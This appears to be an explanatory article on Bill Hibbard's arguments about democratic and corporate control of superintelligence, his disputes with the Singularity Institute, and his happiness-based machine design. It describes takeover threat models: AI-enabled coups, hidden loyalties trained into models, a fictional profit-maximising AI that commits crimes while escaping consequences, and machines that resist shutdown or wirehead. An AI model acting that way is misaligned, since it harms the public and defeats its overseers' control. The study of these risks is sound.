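# Bill Hibbard on democratic and corporate control of superintelligence, 2001–2014

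## Who is Bill Hibbard, and what community was he writing for?

Bill Hibbard (born 1948) is an American computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He became known for software that displays weather data, and since 2001 he has written about superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any human. He argues that such machines will serve the corporations and governments that own them unless the public controls them through law. Between 2001 and 2014 he made this argument mainly to a small circle of AI researchers and technology enthusiasts, when few others gave the subject much thought. The best-organised group in that circle, the Singularity Institute, worried more that a machine would escape everyone's control, including its owners'.

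### A programmer at a weather centre

Hibbard entered the University of Wisconsin in 1966 and did very well in mathematics, earning honourable mentions in two years of the Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. By his own account in *My Career at SSEC* (Hibbard 2006), he then lost most of the 1970s to alcohol. He left Princeton's graduate school within a semester, completed a master's degree in computer science at Wisconsin in 1974, and stopped drinking in January 1977. In March 1978 he took a programming job at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC) under Verner Suomi, a pioneer of weather satellites. He stayed until he retired, apart from about three years in private ventures in the early 1980s.

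His best-known program, Vis5D, let scientists watch the output of a weather model as a moving 3-D picture and turn it around while it ran. A weather model calculates temperature, wind and other quantities at every point of a three-dimensional grid, at each time step. Its output therefore has three dimensions of space, one of time, and one for the list of quantities. Hibbard and his colleagues gave the program away with its source code, and he believes it was the first open-source visualization system. The European weather forecasting centre in Reading, the US National Weather Service and the US Air Force all used it in some form.

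He then wrote VisAD, which SSEC describes as a library of components for displaying and analysing numerical data of many kinds, so that other programmers can build their own systems from it. The first version brought him a PhD in 1995, at the age of 47, though he thought it a poor piece of software. The rewrite in the Java language, which he began in 1996, did much better. Open code mattered to him, and so did the question of who owns the systems everyone depends on. In 2003 he wrote a column against Microsoft's market power under the title *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?*

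Hibbard had been interested in machine intelligence since a university course in 1969. At SSEC he wrote, for fun, a program for the board game Othello that used machine learning to adjust how it evaluated positions, and none of his colleagues could beat it. He began to study the subject seriously only in 2000. By then he ran a column in *Computer Graphics*, the newsletter of the graphics society SIGGRAPH. That year the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave a SIGGRAPH keynote on intelligent machines, which was so well received that the organisers invited him back the next day. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) took up the same subject in the column. It was Hibbard's first publication on AI, and he opened it by more or less apologising to his computer graphics readers for the change of topic.

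He retired in July 2004, at 56. Money for his visualization work was getting hard to find, and he felt that VisAD was close to the ultimate expression of his ideas. According to On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine, he then wrote and spoke about AI full time. He kept an office at the centre and a web page there for what he called the Machine Intelligence Project. SSEC still hosts the page, which calls for "collective, democratic control over this technology". His memoir describes many quarrels with managers who, in his view, treated his ideas as a threat to their power. Those quarrels may have contributed to his distrust of large organisations, though he does not draw the link himself.

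### The circle he wrote for

Hibbard argued with other people interested in superintelligence mostly by email. The most important mailing list here was SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". The name comes from a scale that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, created to sort people by how much future technology they could hear about without alarm. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* sorts readers by which level they can face with "calm acceptance", and Level 4 is the highest. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky warned people who wanted to join one of the list's online chats that SL4 was more for advanced topics than for going over the basics.

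Besides SL4, there was a list called AGI for people interested in building artificial general intelligence, which is AI able to handle the full range of tasks a human mind can. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, had their own lists. People often wrote to several of these lists at once. When Hibbard objected to a draft chapter in June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Two draft papers*, which he sent to SL4 with copies to the AGI list and two transhumanist lists.

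Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no university training. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI, but then came to think that a badly designed superintelligence would be a catastrophe. He called the alternative Friendly AI, a superintelligence built so that its goals stay good for humanity. The institute, abbreviated SIAI in writing from the period, was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Hibbard (2003) first criticized the institute at length in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, when he was 55 and Yudkowsky was 23.

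That exchange shows roughly how the circle worked. Hibbard posted his critique to the AGI and SL4 lists on 9 May 2003. The institute replied, he responded, and other subscribers joined in. By 26 May the discussion had split into so many threads that Hibbard (2003) gathered them into one long message, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, with numbered policy options and answers to nine objections. There were no referees, and nobody needed a degree or an institutional position to take part. Hibbard was in a minority on SL4, where by his own count most members wanted AI left unregulated.

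Ben Goertzel, who was involved in nearly every part of this community, was on better terms with Hibbard. Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics and has spent his career trying to build AGI. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* lists him as both chief executive of the AI company Novamente and the institute's director of research. The Singularity Summits were the institute's public conferences, and they drew people from beyond the mailing lists. The 2008 speakers included Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the investor Peter Thiel and Intel's chief technology officer. Hibbard had mixed feelings about these events. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, the running list of writings he keeps on his website, he complained in an entry for 2006 that the first summit needed a speaker who favoured regulating AI without banning it.

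An academic venue also opened in 2008, when Goertzel and others started an annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. At the first one, Hibbard presented a technical paper on prediction, a workshop paper on open-source AI and a talk called *AI Politics*. He presented papers again in 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2014, though a 2009 workshop turned down one called *Temptation*. His relations with the institute improved. In 2012 he won its prize for AGI safety work and became one of its research associates. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, published a dialogue with him, co-wrote an article with him and interviewed him about his last book.

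Hibbard wanted the public to take charge of AI, but a few mailing lists and a specialist conference gave him only a small audience. Throughout this period he also tried to reach general readers, chiefly through the letters page of the *New York Times*. The paper printed his letter *Superintelligent machines – partner or master?* in September 2008 and another, on superintelligence and the financial crisis, that October. It did not print *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, which he submitted as an opinion piece in 2010.

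### The vocabulary of the debate

The philosopher Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the ablest people at almost everything, including scientific creativity and "general wisdom and social skills". Hibbard, who uses the term "super-intelligent machine", emphasizes social skill. In his 2001 column, he describes the essential feature of such a machine as the ability to maintain close relationships, and hold simultaneous conversations, with billions of people. Much of his later argument about power depends on this idea.

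The singularity is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that intelligence rises explosively. If people can build a machine that designs machines better than they can, it can design a still better one, and so on, and each round may take less time than the last. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The coming technological singularity* (1993), compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Hibbard (2001) made the same comparison in *Götterdämmerung*, the draft of his first book, and put the event "only a few generations away". Writers have used the word loosely ever since, and AISafety.info's *What are the differences between a singularity* notes that people who work on AI alignment now rarely use it.

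In the 2003 discussion, Goertzel said the real disagreement was over how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level to superintelligent. A hard takeoff would be too fast for society to react, while a soft takeoff would be slow enough for governments and the public to do something. Goertzel thought the institute's arguments fitted a hard takeoff, in which one project has a radical insight and its AI then improves itself. He thought Hibbard's proposals for regulation and review made sense only if the approach was gradual. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard". Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, partly because of technical difficulties and partly because good judgement takes experience. People need decades to mature, and a more intelligent machine might learn faster but also have more to learn.

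In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives positive or negative rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. This is hard because rewards often come late. A chess program that loses on move 40 has to work out that its mistake was on move 12. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hibbard regards reinforcement learning as the essence of intelligence in both animals and machines. Animals have built-in rewards, such as food and the avoidance of pain, which he calls emotions in people. A machine's designer must choose its rewards, which Hibbard calls its reinforcement values.

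A utility function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. In his 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard explained why he thinks the idea covers any machine able to make up its mind. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes, and its preferences are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C it also prefers A to C. Then numbers such as 3, 2 and 1 will represent its preferences. If instead it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the numbers would have to satisfy

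u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible, but such an agent could not settle on a choice among the three anyway. None of this makes the preferences good ones. A machine that cares only about its owner's profits has a perfectly respectable utility function.

In practice an agent rarely knows what outcome an action will bring, so it needs an estimate. Hibbard writes v(ha) for the expected value of action a after a history h, where h is everything the agent has observed and done. His example is a program, built by the company DeepMind, that learned to play Atari video games. For that program, v(ha) is the predicted score after a given move, and h is only the latest screen image.

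### The main works, 2001–2014

The 2001 column summarized the draft of *Super-Intelligent Machines*, which came out the following year. The book has twenty chapters, including one called "Public Education and Control". Probably few people read the book. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the publisher charged more than $100 a copy and that he had no right to give away electronic copies, which is largely why he put his 2014 book online for free.

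- **2001:** *Super-intelligent Machines*, the *Computer Graphics* column and the first statement of his position.
- **2002:** *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the book.
- **2003:** *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the start of his long dispute with the Singularity Institute.
- **2004:** *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a symposium paper on how intelligence works.
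- **2005:** *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, an essay on both halves of his case.
- **2008:** *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, a journal article that refines the ideas of the book.
- **2008:** *Open Source AI*, a paper for a workshop at the first AGI conference.
- **2012:** *Model-based Utility Functions*, a mathematical paper on how to stop an agent from deluding itself.
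- **2012:** *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the conference paper that won the institute's prize.
- **2014:** *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book that combines the technical papers with chapters on politics.

### How soon he expected it

In 2001 Hibbard thought Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines in about 30 years was too optimistic and predicted them "within about 100 years" instead. Two years later he said they could be decades away, because no current research was making real progress on connecting words to experience. He thought a machine could not reason about horses unless it connected the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of one. By 2015 he had accepted Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He admitted that his own forecasting record was poor, having bet in 1983 that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013.

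At the end of 2026, AI models can carry out long programming tasks and prove new mathematical theorems. They cannot yet do everything a human mind can, but they reached this point in roughly the first quarter of Hibbard's hundred-year estimate, and Kurzweil's estimate of thirty years now looks much better. Hibbard was right that this progress would require far faster computers, but the models made it largely by learning from text, which he had not thought would be enough.

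## Why did Hibbard expect superintelligence to concentrate power?

Hibbard expected superintelligence to concentrate power because it would make intelligence something money can buy. Rich people and large organisations have always been able to buy land, factories and weapons, but nobody could buy a mind much better than everyone else's. Once that changes, he argued, the owners of the best minds will outthink the rest of humanity and no longer need its labour or soldiers. He saw films about machines at war with mankind as a distraction from this danger. In *Temptation*, Hibbard (2009) thought it more likely that AI would give "a small group of humans power over the rest of us". A year later, in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, he agreed with several experts who were more optimistic that the machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans".

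### Roughly equal minds

Hibbard's argument starts from the claim that all humans are about equally intelligent compared with the machines that may one day exist. In the 2001 column, he noted that the highest IQ on record was about 200, only twice the average, while the largest computer of the time had perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. Hibbard (2003), in *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?*, added trucks and buildings to the comparison and called brains "very democratically distributed among humans". This is a poor use of IQ, because a score records only where someone ranks among other people. A person with an IQ of 200 does not have twice as much of anything as a person with 100, so comparing that ratio with a ratio of computer speeds makes little sense.

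Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, gave a better argument that people differ little in ability. Computers had by then matched the skill that set the chess champion Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but they were nowhere near matching the skills he shared with everybody, such as language. If the shared skills are so much harder to build, then the differences between people are small. Computers now converse fluently, so the example is dated, but they did take decades longer to learn to talk than to beat Kasparov, as one would expect from the argument.

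Hibbard then linked this equality of minds to social equality. Over the long run, most countries have abolished slavery, many have replaced monarchs with elected governments, and states have begun to educate children and support the elderly. He attributed this trend to people's roughly equal intelligence and to the social side of human nature, which includes emotions such as gratitude and guilt and an instinct for spotting cheats. His evidence for that instinct was the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about how to check whether a rule holds. Most people fail an abstract version but succeed when the rule concerns a social obligation.

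Hibbard took the idea of a social contract, a bargain in which people accept common rules for the sake of peace, from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes based that bargain on equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others, so nobody is safe enough to do without the rules. Hibbard reasoned about intelligence as Hobbes had about strength. Someone with little to fear or gain from other people has little reason to bargain with them.

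Hibbard's argument depends only on the claim that roughly equal intelligence allows the many to understand what the few are doing, organise against it and sometimes win. That is much easier to defend than the claim that equal intelligence guarantees equal power, which is false. People were no less equal in intelligence under the pharaohs, and Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, pointed out that some citizens of modern democracies own nearly a million times as much as the average person.

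The 2008 article also discussed how the law treats people differently according to their mental ability. Children have a separate legal system, courts excuse people who cannot understand that their actions are wrong, and in the first half of the twentieth century the United States and other countries forcibly sterilised mentally disabled people. Hibbard concluded that a society with an enormous range of intelligence would certainly give people different rights. Different treatment is not always worse, since his examples include the US Supreme Court's 2002 ruling against executing mentally disabled offenders. But in every case the more capable group decides what protection the less capable group gets.

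### Minds for sale

Hibbard expected machines more intelligent than people, along with enhancements to human brains, to end the rough equality of human intelligence. Both would come in different sizes, and larger ones would cost more. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, a talk at the 2011 AGI conference, he described a feedback loop. If a person's intelligence depends on the brain they can afford, and their wealth depends on their intelligence, each increases the other. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) repeated the point, predicting a world with a few very intelligent brains and many lesser ones, including natural human brains.

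A small calculation shows what the loop requires. Suppose one person starts with ten times the wealth of another. If both earn 5 per cent a year, the richer one is still ten times richer after fifty years. If a better mind lets the richer one earn 10 per cent while the other goes on earning 5, the ratio after fifty years is

10 × (1.10 / 1.05)^50 ≈ 102.

So the loop widens the gap only if extra intelligence keeps raising the rate of return and the poorer person cannot buy similar intelligence cheaply. The second condition has only partly held. AI companies sell the same models to almost anyone at low prices, but a bank can afford to run thousands of copies of a model day and night, and the company that trained a model can use it before anyone else.

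Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the revised text of his 2014 book, added a point about social mobility. Nobody can currently buy a first-rate mind, so talented people can come from any background. He cites Bill Gates, Warren Buffett, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama as people who rose from "relatively humble beginnings". The first two are odd choices, since Gates's father was a prominent lawyer and Buffett's a congressman, but the general point is sound. If the rich can buy better minds than people are born with, talent will no longer help poorer people rise. Death also redistributes fortunes, and Hibbard warned in the 2008 article that people who live indefinitely and keep buying more intelligence could eventually more or less own the world.

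Hibbard also expected machines to leave practically everyone without work. In *The Next Miracle*, his entry for a 2006 *Vanity Fair* essay contest, he traced growing inequality in the United States to machines that had replaced farm and factory workers and to technologies that let companies move jobs abroad. New, well-paid jobs did not make up for the lost jobs or for the bargaining power workers had lost with them. He expected the process to continue until machines did every job better and more cheaply. By the time of the 2014 book, he could point to a three-decade fall in labour's share of income worldwide. In the long run, he thought, only people who owned intelligent machines or had enhanced minds would have an economic role.

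Workers' loss of bargaining power matters more to Hibbard's argument than their loss of income, which a government could replace with pensions for all. A strike only works against an employer who needs workers. The 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* starts from the same worry and describes a coming "crisis of human irrelevance".

In 2014, Hibbard thought the most likely outcome was that the most intelligent minds would be compassionate and provide for everyone. Ordinary people would live comfortably and spend their time on family, sport, games and art, but would have no say in what happens. He called this "bread and circuses".

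Hibbard expected ordinary people to lose their say because of language. The most intelligent minds would discuss and settle the future of humanity in languages that ordinary people could never learn, because they have too few neurons. In 2008, he compared this to a young child being unable to follow a conversation between adults, though the gap would be far wider. One such mind might understand the dealings of billions of people in a "single thought". If these minds had values like ours, they would exclude less intelligent people from important decisions, as adults now exclude children.

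This step is weaker than it looks, because people can control things they do not fully understand if someone honest explains the choices and they can see the results. Few voters can follow a technical argument between central bankers, but they notice inflation and can vote out a government that fails to control it. Patients consent to operations they could not perform. With superintelligence, however, the explanation would have to come from the machines or the people who own them, and ordinary citizens would have no independent way to check it. Hibbard argued for public access to AI designs partly to solve that problem.

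### Armies without soldiers

Robot soldiers would remove a check on rulers' power. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, units ordered to storm the Russian parliament did not carry out the order, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In 2005, Hibbard worried that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule "without the need for the cooperation of citizen soldiers". He pointed to the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a project to automate and network the battlefield. Its estimated cost of $127 billion made it the largest project in US military history. Critics of such weapons mostly asked whether a machine should decide to kill. Hibbard thought that question deserved a public debate, but he worried more about rule by a small group. The Army cancelled Future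 Combat Systems in 2009, and the armed drones that later spread came from other programmes.

In his 2014 book, Hibbard expected robot weapons eventually to be more precise than human soldiers, so the objection that they kill the wrong people would weaken over time while the danger of a coup would grow. Having decent leaders at present would not help much. Armies judge foreign threats by capabilities as well as intentions, and he thought citizens should judge their own governments' robots the same way.

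Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) analysed this danger in much more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Like Hibbard, they start from the fact that anyone who seizes power has needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running. AI that can do this work removes that need. They describe three ways a small group could use it to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which the army and the civil service might later adopt without knowing it. Or the few people with access to the most advanced models could keep for themselves abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match.

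Davidson and colleagues' largest addition to Hibbard's account is the hidden loyalty. Hibbard wrote mainly about institutions that openly build machines to serve their own interests, whereas Davidson and colleagues also consider a plot against the institution from inside it. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so their evidence comes from historical coups and reasoning about future systems. But by 2025 the research organisation Forethought could treat the subject as a practical problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which it published that year, lists "AI-enabled autocracies" next to new weapons of mass destruction among the challenges it expects.

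### Who chooses what the machine wants

None of this would follow if good people decided what the machines were for, but Hibbard expected wealthy organisations to decide. The Singularity Institute hoped that the best researchers would build the first superintelligence and build it well. In his 2003 critique, Hibbard agreed that the key ideas would come from individual researchers, many of whom would want to benefit everyone, but he argued that they would not own the result. Wealthy organisations would read their ideas in the open literature, hire them, or buy their work. He contrasted the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks with the $5,000,000,000 computers that would run the most powerful AIs. Companies have since spent more than $5 billion on single data-centre sites.

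Hibbard expected whoever owned the computers to choose reinforcement values that matched their own. Corporations would build machines to make profits, and governments would build them to gain political and military power. He did not think that the people in charge had to be wicked. In the 2008 article, he describes mining companies whose operations poisoned people living near their mines. He argues that the shareholders would have been horrified to see this in their own lives, but it happened far away and the company stood between them and the victims. A human manager in such a company has a conscience that may sometimes interfere with making profits. A machine built only to raise profits has no conscience, and existing laws and customs had never had to deal with a "combination of super-intelligence and absolute lack of compassion".

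Governments could also take research by force. As a precedent, Hibbard cited the 1970s, when he said the US government seized work on effective cryptography and stopped researchers from publishing it. In the best-known case, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. In the spring of 1978 he received a secrecy order, which the National Security Agency had requested under a 1951 law. He risked prison if he published or even discussed the invention.

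Davida and his university protested in public, and the government withdrew the order within a couple of months. The case therefore only partly supports Hibbard. The government claimed the power to silence a researcher and tried to use it, but backed down once newspapers took an interest. Open academic research in cryptography went on to flourish. A government might fight harder over superintelligence, which would be far more valuable to it than one encryption device. Training a superintelligence also takes equipment too large for one researcher to move.

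The 2014 book puts the question of whom a machine serves into a formula. Let D be the set of people the machine serves, and let u_d be the value that person d gives to an outcome. The machine tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

u(outcome) = Σ c(d) × u_d(outcome), where the weights c(d) add up to 1.

A machine for the public would give everyone the same weight. A corporation might weight people in proportion to the shares they own. In the extreme case, one person has a weight of 1 and everybody else has 0. The corporation's machine would carry out a plan that raised the value for every shareholder by 0.1 and lowered it for everyone else by 0.5, because people without shares would have no weight. The three machines could be otherwise identical, so engineers could solve the hardest technical problems of AI safety and still build a machine for a single billionaire. Hibbard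 added that a machine serving a few people would have good reason to spy on everyone, since information about others would help it serve its owners better.

All this assumes that owners can get such machines to do what they want, but one of Hibbard's own stories gives reason to doubt it. In his 2014 book, he imagines a corporation called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion they can talk to. The companions all connect to one central AI, which builds a model of human society too large for any person to understand. The chief executive therefore cannot evaluate the AI's plans and gives up trying, telling it, "Do what's best for the corporation. Maximize profits." The AI then does whatever raises profits, including committing serious crimes if it can avoid the legal consequences.

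The executive in this story has an enormously profitable machine and very little control over it. If the instruction had been slightly wrong, or the machine had carried it out in an unexpected way, the owners could have suffered along with everybody else. That was the Singularity Institute's main fear, and Yudkowsky concluded from it that rival groups had nothing to fight over. Power can end up in the hands of a few people only if their instructions work reasonably well.

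Hibbard thought the technical problems of controlling AI would be solved because nearly everyone wants them solved. In his 2011 talk, he expected strong political support for designs that stop AI from taking control of all humans or from "wireheading", which means feeding itself rewards without doing its job. Owners want both as much as the public does. There is no such common interest in making AI serve everyone equally, and he expected politics to favour "teaming AI with wealthy and powerful humans". This is a good argument about where money and effort will go, but people may still fail to find the technical solutions they want.

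Hibbard also argued against counting on the owners to be kind. His 2014 book cites psychology experiments in which people with power sought less information about others and stereotyped them more, and in which people from lower social classes were better at judging emotions. Many small experiments of this kind have failed to replicate. The historical record of small ruling groups, which Hibbard mentions more briefly, is stronger evidence.

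### The machine that knows everyone

Hibbard thought social knowledge was an instrument of power peculiar to AI, unlike older instruments such as armies and money. Biologists have suggested that early humans evolved larger brains because these let them maintain relationships in groups of 150 to 200, and a person today can still know only about 200 others well. Hibbard saw no reason for a machine to have such a limit. From 2005 he proposed measuring a mind's intelligence by the number of people it can know well. He considered this more practical than IQ because he could not see what a machine IQ of a million would mean, and because the number of people a mind knows well bears directly on its power.

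Politicians and advertisers work with population statistics, such as how many women over fifty favour a certain policy. A machine that knew everyone would know what each of those women thought, who had persuaded her, and whom she might persuade. In 2008, Hibbard suggested that the search histories Google already kept for hundreds of millions of people might grow into detailed models of their minds once its servers could hold a conversation. The Omniscience AI uses such a model to predict which products and ideas will spread by word of mouth, and then to promote public policies that suit its company.

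AI still lacked the necessary command of language, so progress in language made the danger seem closer to Hibbard. In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and on 3 March Hibbard followed with the essay *When Future Watsons Play Politics*. By 2016 he was imagining children who learn to talk by talking with machines. In *Preserving Human Freedom in the Information Age*, Hibbard (2020) described how an AI could persuade people at two levels. It would model each person's mind to find the best way to persuade them, and it would model society to coordinate what it told different people, so that friends and neighbours added to the pressure.

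In 2001, Hibbard expected intelligent servers to consolidate into one or a few machines. He relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Counting users in millions, networks of 60 million and 40 million users have values of 60² = 3,600 and 40² = 1,600, or 5,200 together. A single network with all 100 million users would have a value of 100² = 10,000, nearly twice as much. Customers therefore move to the larger network, and the smaller one fails. Hibbard thought the same would happen to intelligent servers until one machine was everyone's close friend and any two people were connected through it.

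In his 2003 column, Hibbard argued that without antitrust prosecutions, Standard Oil could have refused to sell petrol to anyone driving a car it had not made. It would then have owned the car industry, and in time perhaps the whole economy. Microsoft had already used its control of operating systems to take over web browsers. The column discusses AI only at the end, but the analogy is easy to extend, because a company whose machine everyone consults could steer them towards its other products. Hibbard trusted that voters would normally get fed up with a monopoly and eventually elect a government that enforced the law. That remedy would be much less reliable against a monopoly that could influence how people vote.

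Metcalfe's law is a weak basis for the prediction. In 2006 the engineers Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued that it greatly exaggerates the value of large networks, because most of the possible connections in them are worth very little. They proposed that value grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of users. By that formula, merging the two networks above adds about 4 per cent to their total value, compared with 92 per cent under Metcalfe's law. The law also describes networks whose users want to reach each other, such as telephone networks, whereas someone who asks an AI model for help with a tax form hardly cares how many other people use it.

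Other forces do push towards concentration. Very few organisations can afford the computers, and a company with many users collects data that its rivals lack. In January 2017, Hibbard noted a remark by Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, that "data is the defensible barrier, not algorithms". So far these forces have produced a small group of competing companies in the United States and China, whose models are often close in ability.

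By 2014 Hibbard had changed his mind and thought there would likely be several superintelligent systems, each serving its own owners, but this did not reassure him. When a trader who uses AI makes money, someone else usually loses it, and competition leaves little time for ethics. Nations and companies barely able to build such a system might cut corners to do so. The systems might also decide that fighting was too dangerous and agree on a common utility function, but they would negotiate it for the people they served, leaving everyone else unrepresented. Competition can stop any one company from ruling, but it does little for people who own no part of any of these companies. Hibbard called the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma", since a single system would have absolute power and the behaviour of many would be impossible to predict.

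### From knowing people to steering them

Even a machine that knew everyone might not be able to control them, just as an accurate forecast does not change the weather. Hibbard, who spent his career at a weather centre, explained in the 2005 essay that small errors grow quickly in a complex system, so no computer can predict the weather very far ahead. Minds are even harder to predict, he argued, because they make predictions themselves and change their behaviour accordingly. He raised this as a reason for caution about life after the singularity, but it also counts against his claim that a machine would have precise answers to social questions. He came close to saying so in 2001, when he predicted that the machine would be a nearly infallible investor and that this would help make the stock market disappear.

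But a companion that talks to people, unlike a weather forecast, can act on what it predicts. It can try an argument, see how the person responds, and try another. By 2025, researchers had run some large experiments to test whether this works.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested something close to Hibbard's idea. They had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 did about as well as human opponents. With them, its odds of moving the participant towards its side were 81 per cent higher than a human's, though the uncertainty is wide, from 26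 to 161 per cent. A handful of facts evidently made GPT-4 more persuasive, and Google holds far more than that about its users.

A much larger project suggests that personal knowledge matters less than this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. A conversation with a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a message it had written, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. But giving the model information about the person added less than one point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use a better strategy did so by up to 27 per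 cent. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, and the models that persuaded best also made more false claims.

The British study had many more participants, so its result deserves more weight. It counts against the idea that a machine gains its power from knowing each person well, at least when the machine has only a few facts or survey answers about someone and about ten minutes to change their opinion. Hibbard had in mind a companion that talks to someone every day for years, perhaps from childhood, and also talks to all their friends. No experiment has come near those conditions. Outside an experiment, people can also close the conversation or consult a rival company's model, so competition does have some value. However, the methods that worked best in the British study were training and instructions, both of which the model's owner controls.

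## What values did he want machines to have, and would they have been safe?

Hibbard wanted the most powerful machines to have one basic motive, the happiness of all humans, whatever their owners preferred. He proposed a design for such a machine in 2001, revised it in 2004 and 2005, and defended it against Yudkowsky, who argued that it would destroy the world. In 2012 Hibbard acknowledged a serious error in the design and replaced it with a mathematical design. The original would have been unsafe because of that error and because of a second problem that he never accepted.

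### Love instead of laws

Hibbard sketched the design in his 2001 column. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser permanently into a much more powerful machine. That machine would receive a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy, and Hibbard called the resulting motive love. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, so that it could act now to make people happy later.

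The best-known alternative came from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who in 1942 gave his robots three laws: never harm a human or let one come to harm, obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless that breaks either of the others. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), he asked who would judge the hard cases. He argued that the laws would protect nobody if the machines judged themselves, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. He compared such laws to expert systems, programs that run on hand-written rules and never produced general intelligence because no fixed set of rules covers the real world.

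He still held this view in 2015, when he told Muehlhauser about a case then before the US Supreme Court. The judges had to decide what the words "established by the state" meant in a health-care law of 363,086 words.

Hibbard was right that rules are ambiguous, but so is happiness. People disagree about whether a contented drug addict is happy. A machine trained on examples instead of given rules still has to settle such cases, and it does so in a way that nobody wrote down, whereas people can at least read the ambiguous wording of a law.

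Hibbard also insisted that a machine should have no values in its own interest, because people would not understand its thoughts and so could not tell when it was favouring itself. He applied this even to affection. Someone who loves you wants to be with you, but a machine with that desire might never leave you alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people want its company. In the 2002 paper he accepted that a machine would acquire some interests anyway, such as making its predictions more accurate, which would help it make people happy. He thought such interests were safe because they served human ones.

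A machine may acquire more computers, or stop people from switching it off, to serve its main goal. These actions are safe only if that goal is right, and a machine with a slightly wrong goal has just as much reason to take them. In his 2005 essay, Hibbard dealt with part of this danger by adding that a machine should take more computing resources only when it predicts a net gain in human happiness. By 2015 he was telling Muehlhauser that any design for powerful AI should come with an explanation of how it avoids the kind of unintended actions that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described.

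Hibbard wanted enhanced humans to have to accept the same values. In 2001 he expected people to move their minds into machines to live longer and think better. He would have allowed this only if they took on a built-in love for everyone, which he hoped would wear away the selfish emotions they brought with them.

### Whose happiness, and what kind

A machine that serves everyone needs some way to combine different people's happiness, and in 2001 Hibbard warned against using the average. Suppose five people have happiness scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2 out of 10. The average is 6.8. If the unhappy person dies, it rises to 8, so a machine that maximises the average has a reason to kill unhappy people. Hibbard's model was a mother's love for her children, because she values each of them and gives the most attention to those who need it most.

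In 2005 he turned this into a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked how people would want society to distribute wealth if they did not know their own place in it, and argued that they would try to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Hibbard wanted machines to do the same with happiness by making the least happy people happier. This would also stop a majority from using the machines to oppress a minority.

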